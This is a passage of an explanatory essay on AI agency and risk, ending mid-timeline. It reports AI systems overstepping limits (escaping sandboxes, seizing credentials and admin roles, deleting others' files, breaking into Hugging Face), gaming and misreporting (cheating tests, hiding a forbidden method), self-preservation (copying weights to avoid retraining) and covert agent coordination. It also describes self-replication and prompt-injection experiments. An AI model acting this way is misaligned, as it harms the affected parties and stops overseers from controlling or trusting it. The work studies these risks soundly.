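A character can do harm in ordinary conversation. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. When tested in ordinary conversations, the model never gave harmful advice if the user stayed polite. When the user turned rude, it did so 16 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for a version trained only on the harmless stories. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model ended up recommending that the user bypass the breaker.

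The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the 16 per cent doesn't measure how common it is in models that people use. The model had no tools, but a user who believed its advice would do the rewiring themselves. The model also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. Stories about helpful people who turn nasty may therefore be worse training material than stories about obvious villains.

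Self-replication and hacking require running something on a computer. A model without tools can't do either unless a person runs its code or gives it access, so the paperclip program is only text until someone runs it. Even then, a sandbox and narrow permissions limit the damage. But a model can gain power just by influencing its readers. Armstrong's tool gains power when people get used to following its advice, which doesn't violate any technical restriction. A manager persuaded by a plan can also give the model the budget and passwords that a careful administrator had withheld.

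## When users and surrounding software supply the goal

Most people who give a model passwords and a budget do so without having to be persuaded. Companies sell models as agents, and customers grant whatever access the job requires and state the goal in their first message. In the early 2010s, it was far from obvious that the industry would develop this way. Some people expected powerful AI to give advice and leave the acting to people, which would have made it much easier to defend the claim that a model has no goals.

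### The tool AI proposal

The best-known version of that expectation came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the institute, a nonprofit that worried about superintelligent AI with goals harmful to people, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

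Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the next-best actions, while the agent carries out A. Since a programmer can usually write either second step, Karnofsky thought that tools "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI.

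He answered some objections. If the tool needed more data, it could say so and let people collect it. Once parts of the review had proved reliable, people might let the tool skip them. If someone built an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, that person would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

In both sets of instructions, the calculation is aimed at P, which comes from outside the AI. A tool in this sense has no goals of its own, but every question it answers contains a goal.

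Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He allowed that a planning tool might be the best design, but he thought "show the user a plan" concealed most of the difficulty. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't check for themselves how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the answer. If the designers require explanations that people can understand, the tool has to choose among explanations by their effect on the user. It may choose a false explanation if it scores them by how good the resulting outcome is, or a self-fulfilling forecast if it scores them by accuracy.

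Yudkowsky also disputed that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without user approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them, but in most cases consultation takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern turned that last point into a general forecast, arguing that systems that act will outsell systems that only advise and will also be more intelligent.

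The commercial half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the slowest step in a process. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Gwern describes a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Making the machine ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the machine alone can more than double the speed of the process. So the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The person's contribution may also shrink. Gwern reports that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks, increasingly decided chess games between human-computer teams.

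The argument about intelligence is that an agent can always choose just to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is useless. It could be much better, because it can also choose what to read, how long to compute, which experiment to run and what to save for later. Gwern cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by training on human games, then surpassed every human player by playing against itself. But the argument compares the best possible systems, and we can't tell from it how large the gap will be or whether anyone can train the better system safely.

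Karnofsky partly changed his mind, as he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Because of reinforcement learning, he now thought effective agents might be much easier and faster to build than effective tools. He also now expected it to be extremely hard to see how a neural network reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach might work, but saw a greater risk that it wouldn't.

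### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, who compared text models to forklifts, accepts that people will build agents and that the agents will be useful. He disagrees with Gwern about where their intelligence comes from. A model that learns from rewards has to act and then wait for a result, and Barak argues that nobody could run trillions of training steps that way. Training on existing text avoids this delay. He therefore expects tools and agents to specialise. A share-trading agent built on GPT-4 would be a huge predictor, which took 99.9 per cent of the computing, directed by a small amount of further training and prompts.

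If Barak is right, many agents with conflicting aims can use the same predictor, and a world of many competing AI systems becomes more likely than one dominated by a single system. He adds that this world might not be any safer.

The 99.9 per cent figure describes the models of 2023, before reinforcement learning on long tasks became routine in building agents. It is also a poor guide to where a system's aims come from, because a small part of training can have a large effect on them. In the o3 experiments, for instance, the model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

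### The forecasts in late 2026

In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing chatbots early. But the participant thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could.

Gwern's commercial forecast has held up best. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study probably understates how much the agent does alone, because it leaves out sessions with no person involved, which are a substantial share of use.

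People are also reviewing fewer of an AI's actions themselves, much as Gwern expected. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve individual actions, and they approved 97 per cent of the time. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking the default on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment behind the decision, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests stopped about 5 per cent.

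Anthropic sells the product, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, the drop over a long session looks like ordinary fatigue. The company gave up a review step partly because it worked so badly, whereas Karnofsky had imagined people giving up steps that worked.

People have kept more control over what to do. In the study of Claude Code sessions, they made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. So Yudkowsky was right that software would mostly act without asking, but people are less helpless when shown a machine's plan than his cancer example implies, at least when the plan is for a program they understand.

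He may also have overestimated how hard it would be to get a machine to understand a request. Earlier writers had used the example of a robot told to fill a cauldron to show how easily a literal-minded machine could go wrong. A participant in the 2023 discussion expected that a robot run by a language model would fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if asked.

Karnofsky was right that an AI can work out an answer without acting on it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands as an agent, depending on what the developer chooses. But the model doesn't work by listing and scoring options, as he pictured, and developers have mostly chosen to build agents.

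Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model that Anthropic promotes for long-running tasks, lends it some support. Keeping notes in files improved the model's play in a card game three times as much as it improved an earlier model's. Yet the leading agents still begin as predictors of existing text, as Barak emphasised, and are trained in the same order as AlphaGo. Barak's picture of one predictor serving many people also fits the Claude Code study, in which around 235,000 people used one company's models for their own ends.

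### One request, followed through the loop

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the example of a person who asks for a like button. Suppose the button is for a website's photo page. The job might go as follows.

| Round | Text added since the last round | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | A request to open the page's code |
| 2 | The code | An edit that adds a button |
| 3 | Confirmation of the edit | A request to run the tests |
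| 4 | A failed test, because the site has nowhere to store likes | An edit that adds storage |
| 5 | Confirmation of the edit | A request to run the tests again |
| 6 | A report that every test passed | A message that the button is ready |

The table lists only the new text, but the model also receives all the earlier text. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each call to the model is independent of the last, so the software resends the whole history every time, including the user's request.

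In round 4 the system meets an obstacle and finds a way past it, so it passes William James's test. Nobody had mentioned storage, but the text contained both the request for a button and the reason the button didn't work, so a sensible continuation of that text is a repair. The network doesn't need to remember round 1 or care about round 6 to produce that repair.

If, after round 3, someone replaced the request with an instruction to delete the photo page, the same network would probably start deleting it. If someone only erased the request, the model might still finish the button, because the half-written code makes it fairly clear what the user wanted. By round 4, the goal is in several places in the record, which grows with every round.

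This repetition is expensive. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, then over 100 rounds the model processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, to produce a record of 100,000. Software can store some of the earlier processing for reuse. TechSpot reported that Anthropic cut the price of reading the stored material by 75 per cent when it released Claude Fable 5.1, and expected this to lower the cost of heavy agent use by up to 45 per cent. Developers pay for the repetition because an agent without the record would lose track of its job.

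The surrounding software can also hold part of the goal. Travis Media's *AI Agentic Loops Explained* describes a user who wants 95 per cent of a website's searches to finish within 100 milliseconds. Claude Code makes a change, runs a speed test and tries again, and the user's target determines when it should stop. A model that tended to settle for 140 milliseconds would get the failing result back and have to continue. If the target is impossible, for example because the network connection alone takes 120 milliseconds, the model eventually runs out of honest things to try. The remaining options might include tampering with the speed test, so a cautious user also limits the number of rounds.

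An agent can pursue one outcome for weeks, even though each run of its network lasts only a moment. If its notes include "finish moving the customer records", a new session that opens the notes will resume the job, perhaps weeks later.

These goals are easier to remove than a final goal inside the network would be, because a user can stop the program and delete the notes. But while the loop is running, it can turn a harmless request into a harmful action. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff where an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, someone asked for permission to read billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check blocked both actions.

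The second case is a small example of gaining power. Neither user wanted anything improper. In both cases, the agent made bad decisions about how to do the job, and people now mostly leave those decisions to the agent. Claude has had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so these cases can't show what a model with no aims would do. But failures like these don't require a lasting aim, only a request, an obstacle and a badly chosen way around it.

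### When the user wants the break-in

Suppose the request in round 1 is to get into a particular company's payroll system. As before, the software gives the model the request again at every round, and the model supplies the skill to act on the person's motive. Gwern quotes Bostrom's warning that even a question-answering AI that works exactly as intended could give its operator immense and illegitimate power.

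A model's lack of goals is no protection here. Although the model has no wish to rob the company, it also has no goal that would give it a reason to refuse. If it does refuse, its developers trained it to, and that training is a behavioural restriction. A participant in the 2023 forum discussion observed that a model trained only to follow instructions would not refuse dangerous ones. Refusals, the participant said, come from a later and rather imperfect stage of training.

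The Claude Code study gives a rough idea of who could benefit. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations had a verified success 29 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for people in software. Knowledge of the particular task mattered more. Across all sessions, novices at the task succeeded 15 per cent of the time, while those at intermediate level or above succeeded 28 to 33 per cent of the time. These figures come from ordinary work, and hacking may be different. If the pattern carries over, an attacker wouldn't need to be a programmer but would do much better with some understanding of the target.

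Someone other than the user can also supply a harmful goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's agent will read, such as a web page. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks on several agents, ten times each. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with full access, succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts, and in just under 6 per cent with an automated reviewer switched on. None succeeded against three Claude models that ran with their own automated check, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded without it.

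The tests show an agent pursuing a stranger's goal instead of its user's. The low rate for unguarded Claude models also suggests that most of their resistance came from the models themselves. But the tests are weak evidence for ranking Anthropic against OpenAI, because Anthropic commissioned them and published the results, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

A malicious user is harder to guard against than a malicious web page. Anthropic's check partly works by comparing the agent's actions with what the user wants, and this comparison won't catch a break-in that the user wants. The check also blocks certain actions whatever the user wants, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but the user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand. A criminal using their own computer decides what the agent may access and whether it runs in a sandbox, yet the four-step argument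 relies on limited permissions and a sandbox to contain misuse, among other dangers.

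## What models do when told to copy themselves or break in, and when not told

When a criminal uses a model, the harm depends largely on the model's capability. A company that runs an agent on its own systems also has to worry about the agent's propensity to do harm without being told to. If a tester orders a model to break into a server and it succeeds, the test shows only its capability. If the model did the same when asked only for a sales report, the break-in would also be evidence of its propensity.

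### Told to make a copy

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, test whether the model could earn money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down on its own. The testers connected it to a program that ran its code. OpenAI reported that it was ineffective at these tasks. In the best-known step, the testers had the model get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The model told this lie while doing a task the testers had assigned, and they had assigned the copying too.

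Later models could do more of the steps involved in self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2025. On RepliBench, which splits replication into separate jobs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. In the other test, a fairly small open model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when the testers gave it direct access to a second machine. Neither test required the model to break into another machine first.

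Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the two steps. They gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a named machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that runs the model as an agent. Nobody intervened after that. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results for their first target machine, and its percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

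| Model giving the commands | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen rows show self-replication. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The 81 per cent measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can break into a weak machine and set up another company's model on it. To replicate itself, Claude would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems and probably find much larger hardware.

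Breaking in was easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but only 6 of them ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months later, did better mostly because it was better at installing and starting the copied model. That is skilled but ordinary systems work, and developers have good reason to keep improving models at it.

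If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33 to about 15 per cent, while Opus 4.6's falls only to about 72 per cent. Refusals are a behavioural restriction, but they were unreliable here. Whether a Qwen model refused depended on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone who has an open model's weights can train the refusals away.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. Each copy received the original prompt along with the weights from the one before, so the chain needed no lasting goal inside the network.

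The results are a poor guide to defended networks. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit and no defenses such as a firewall or intrusion detection system, and it stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt gave the agent the target's name. Each target also had the costly processors needed to run a model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck for real self-replication to be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and easy to break into.

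However, defenders can be slow. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Ten days would leave time for 240 one-hour steps, but that would require 240 suitable machines, and nobody has tested whether a model could find that many.

As models have become better at autonomous replication, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it less weight in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed it among the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

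### Copying without an instruction

A test of a model's propensity to do something must not include an instruction to do it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used a looser condition. It examined whether an agent would set up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, but an unsupervised agent may still be following an order. The lab rated 18 models as green (suitable for routine use), yellow (needing stronger safeguards) or red (development or use should stop). For self-replication, most models were green, several reasoning models were yellow, and none was red. An updated edition from February 2026 kept self-replication among its five dangers.

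According to Air and colleagues' summary, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster, a group of computers that share work.

It is hard to know how much a count of self-copying attempts means, because the count doesn't separate routine maintenance from other copying. When too many users slow down a website, an administrator starts more copies of the program that serves its pages, and many companies have software that does this automatically. An agent that runs an overloaded service and starts a second copy of itself may be doing the same thing. If the load requires four copies, an agent that starts five has been a little wasteful. Routine maintenance is a much less convincing explanation if the agent starts forty, puts copies on another team's machines, or keeps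 them running after the load has fallen.

Copying still matters for the four-step argument when the agent has no wish to survive. An agent can copy itself because that looks like a good way to handle heavy traffic. The owner has to pay for the extra computers either way, and a limit on how many copies the agent may start would prevent both kinds of copying.

The best evidence against such a propensity comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Air and colleagues report that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' success rate on related tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

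However, particular circumstances can make a model more likely to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus received extra training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, it copied out its own weights without being told to in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The documents had given it a reason to do so. Models therefore seem to have some tendency to copy themselves when the situation gives them a reason, and very little otherwise. A developer who relies on the low rate in ordinary conditions is assuming that those conditions will continue.

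### Asked to leave the sandbox

In some of the most widely discussed episodes, the model did what the tester asked and then did something more, so they provide both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes a test of an early version. The model was given a sandboxed computer that could reach only a few online services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and to message the researcher running the test. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the test was meant to check how secure the sandbox was.

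The model escaped and sent the message, which the researcher received as an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of how it had escaped on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic describes the posts as an effort to demonstrate success.

Because the model was told to escape, the escape is evidence only of its capability. The evidence of its propensity is that it posted the method publicly without being asked. Posting it was also arguably more harmful than escaping, because anyone who found those pages could have learned how to defeat the barrier.

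The model's weights were on a separate system with much stronger security. Anthropic reports that the model did not show that it could reach them or any of the company's internal systems. The model therefore escaped one sandbox but took no step towards self-replication.

Other incidents happened during ordinary tasks. A researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, and it shut down all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions searched several times for passwords and other credentials, and in some cases gained access to services that staff had deliberately withheld from them. Once, the model came across the exact answer to a question while using a forbidden method. It then worked out its own answer and reasoned that this answer should not be too accurate.

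Attempts at concealment like the last one occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions in internal testing. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds, nearly all with early versions. It believes the final model is greatly improved, though not entirely free of the tendency.

Oddly, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolates propensity. Anthropic's explanation is that the model was more capable and staff gave it more freedom. A lower propensity to overstep reduces expected damage only if greater capability and access don't outweigh it. If a new model oversteps half as often as the old one, but each case does ten times the damage because the model can do more and has wider permissions, the expected damage is five times as high.

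### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Most agents are never told to escape, so how they behave on ordinary jobs is a better guide to what they tend to do. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete such jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the work.

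Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, the four open models ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent.

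A rate of 0.8 per cent sounds negligible, but agents do a great deal of work. Over 1,000 runs, one would expect 0.008 × 1,000 = 8 runs with cheating. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997

So the best model in the test would almost certainly cheat at least once. A company that gave it 1,000 such tasks a day could expect about 2,900 cases of cheating a year. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 628 of the 1,000 tasks a day.

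These figures are rough. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate is also an average over scenarios. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 per cent, but a user whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating much more often than the average suggests. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, so the rate on everyday work may well be lower. Most of the cheating here is minor compared with breaking into another company's servers.

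The strongest models have some of the lowest cheating rates, so capability alone doesn't explain why models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, also found no clear trend with capability, and AISI's researchers think that training methods have a large influence. This is encouraging for developers, who can change how they train a model, but buyers can't assume that every product will behave the same way.

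AISI's tasks resemble hacking more closely. The model has to find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system, and the rules determine which attacks are allowed. None of the prompts told a model to cheat, but every model AISI examined sometimes tried to, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI relied on an automated monitor that misses some cases.

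*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat stops them, using 22 models and 23 security tasks. Without such an instruction, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. Under the strictest instruction, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, they still cheated in 8.5 per cent. For four of the models, adding an instruction made cheating more common.

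Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less and probing the test's own systems more. William James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, with Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him. An agent that switches from one route to another behaves more like Romeo. This is a small worry for anyone who plans to restrict an agent with a list of forbidden actions, because the agent may replace a forbidden action with a more harmful one.

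### Why models overstep

The most alarming explanation, that a model has power or survival as a final goal, has the least support. Such a model should sometimes misbehave in ways unrelated to its task, but investigators keep finding misbehaviour that serves the task. Anthropic is fairly confident that the Mythos Preview incidents were attempts to complete a user's request by unwanted means, and that no version it tested was coherently pursuing some other outcome. Anthropic is judging its own product, although it also published many embarrassing details.

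In a larger search with similar results, Anthropic looked through about 481 million transcripts in 2026 for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during a test and done harm. It found four incidents, all already known, and in each the model kept to the exercise it had been given. The search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would have missed a hidden goal that appeared only in transcripts without those signs.

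An agent that deletes another team's file to free up space, or looks for a password that its job seems to require, is pursuing the goal of its assigned task too hard. These cases damage the argument's first premise, because the model broke the rules even though the engineer who says it has no final goals may be right.

Another possibility, between the two, is that models have learned to aim at whatever a grader will accept. The later versions of o3 showed signs of this. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a few episodes in which the model's internal activity suggested it was reasoning about how the grader would score its work, though none of that reasoning appeared in what it wrote. In one, the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. A habit like that would produce much of the cheating that Gray Swan counts. It may also spread beyond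 cheating, since Faisal reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Some cases may be misunderstandings. If a prompt tells an agent to find a hidden string without specifying which systems are off limits, the agent could read it literally and conclude that any system is allowed. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models' answers often described it as allowed, and the researchers think some models may really have misread the rules.

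The four Anthropic incidents are a better test of this. In all four, Claude was given an exercise against a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but the network was misconfigured and Claude could reach the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic later reran parts of this episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. It seems to have read its instructions literally, and better instructions would probably have helped.

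Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran the episode with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same results without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on.

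Misunderstanding is a weak excuse when it always favours finishing the task. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. Literal reading can't explain the 8.5 per cent of runs in which models cheated under Kouremetis's strictest instruction. The other three-quarters of the cheating went away once the rules were explicit, but that doesn't show misunderstanding caused it. The instruction also came with a threat of failure, so a model that already understood the rules might have stopped because cheating would no longer help it succeed.

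There is strong experimental evidence that agents imitate each other's cheating, at least where they can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on problems and could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

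Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new work. Given a fresh problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

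The role-play view would predict something close to this, because a model continues the text it is given, and the likely continuation of a record full of accepted shortcuts is another shortcut. No goal has to pass from one agent to another. This explanation is relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents shared what *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) calls an unsanctioned message board. But imitating teammates can't explain the 33 per cent who cheated before there was anything to copy, or an agent that oversteps while working alone, as every Claude model did in Anthropic's four incidents. Those agents might have been imitating something in their training text, which is much harder to check.

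Finally, the behavior may result from flaws in the tests themselves. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. An agent given a task with no honest solution can only give up or break the rules, so its behavior there is weak evidence of how often it would break them when an honest solution exists.

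Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. This suspicion could make a model behave better, or make it more willing to attack systems it thinks are simulated. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30 per cent figure to real systems.

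All this is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour, because the conditions that produced it also occur outside laboratories. Office workers often assign impossible tasks without realising it, and administrators leave connections open that they believe are closed. Early versions of Mythos Preview shut down other people's evaluations and looked for credentials while doing real work for Anthropic's staff.

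## A network restriction that failed: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a network that the company had deliberately closed off, and then broke into Hugging Face. This tests the fourth premise, that limited permissions and a sandboxed network contain any remaining danger, better than Anthropic's four incidents, in which Claude could reach the internet because of a misconfigured network.

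### What the agents were allowed to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident independently, the instructions made it clear that agents should use only the specified flaw. This was a behavioural restriction, though evidently a weak one.

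According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Hacking tasks often need extra software, so the agents could install it through an internal service that downloaded it from the internet. This looks like a sensible use of least privilege, because the agents could get the software they needed without general internet access.

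OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for these tests and ran them without the filters that its products use to block hacking requests. It also wasn't running its software for spotting trouble in models' written reasoning. Keeping the agents contained therefore depended mainly on the network restrictions. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", and in principle that isolation should have made up for the reduced refusals.

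About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began on 8 May, during training, on a task that did not involve hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online by attacking the installation service, but failed.

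This is very close to the earlier example of a chatbot told to summarise sales figures from a missing file. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so an instruction to hack can't explain its behaviour.

Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand its significance.

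On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued until 4 July, when the volume of their activity took the service down.

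OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

Erasing the messages did not remove what the model had learned. The research model was being trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Deleting an agent's notes can stop it from resuming an old job, but it does not remove a habit stored in the model's weights.

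### From the first connection to disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
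| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
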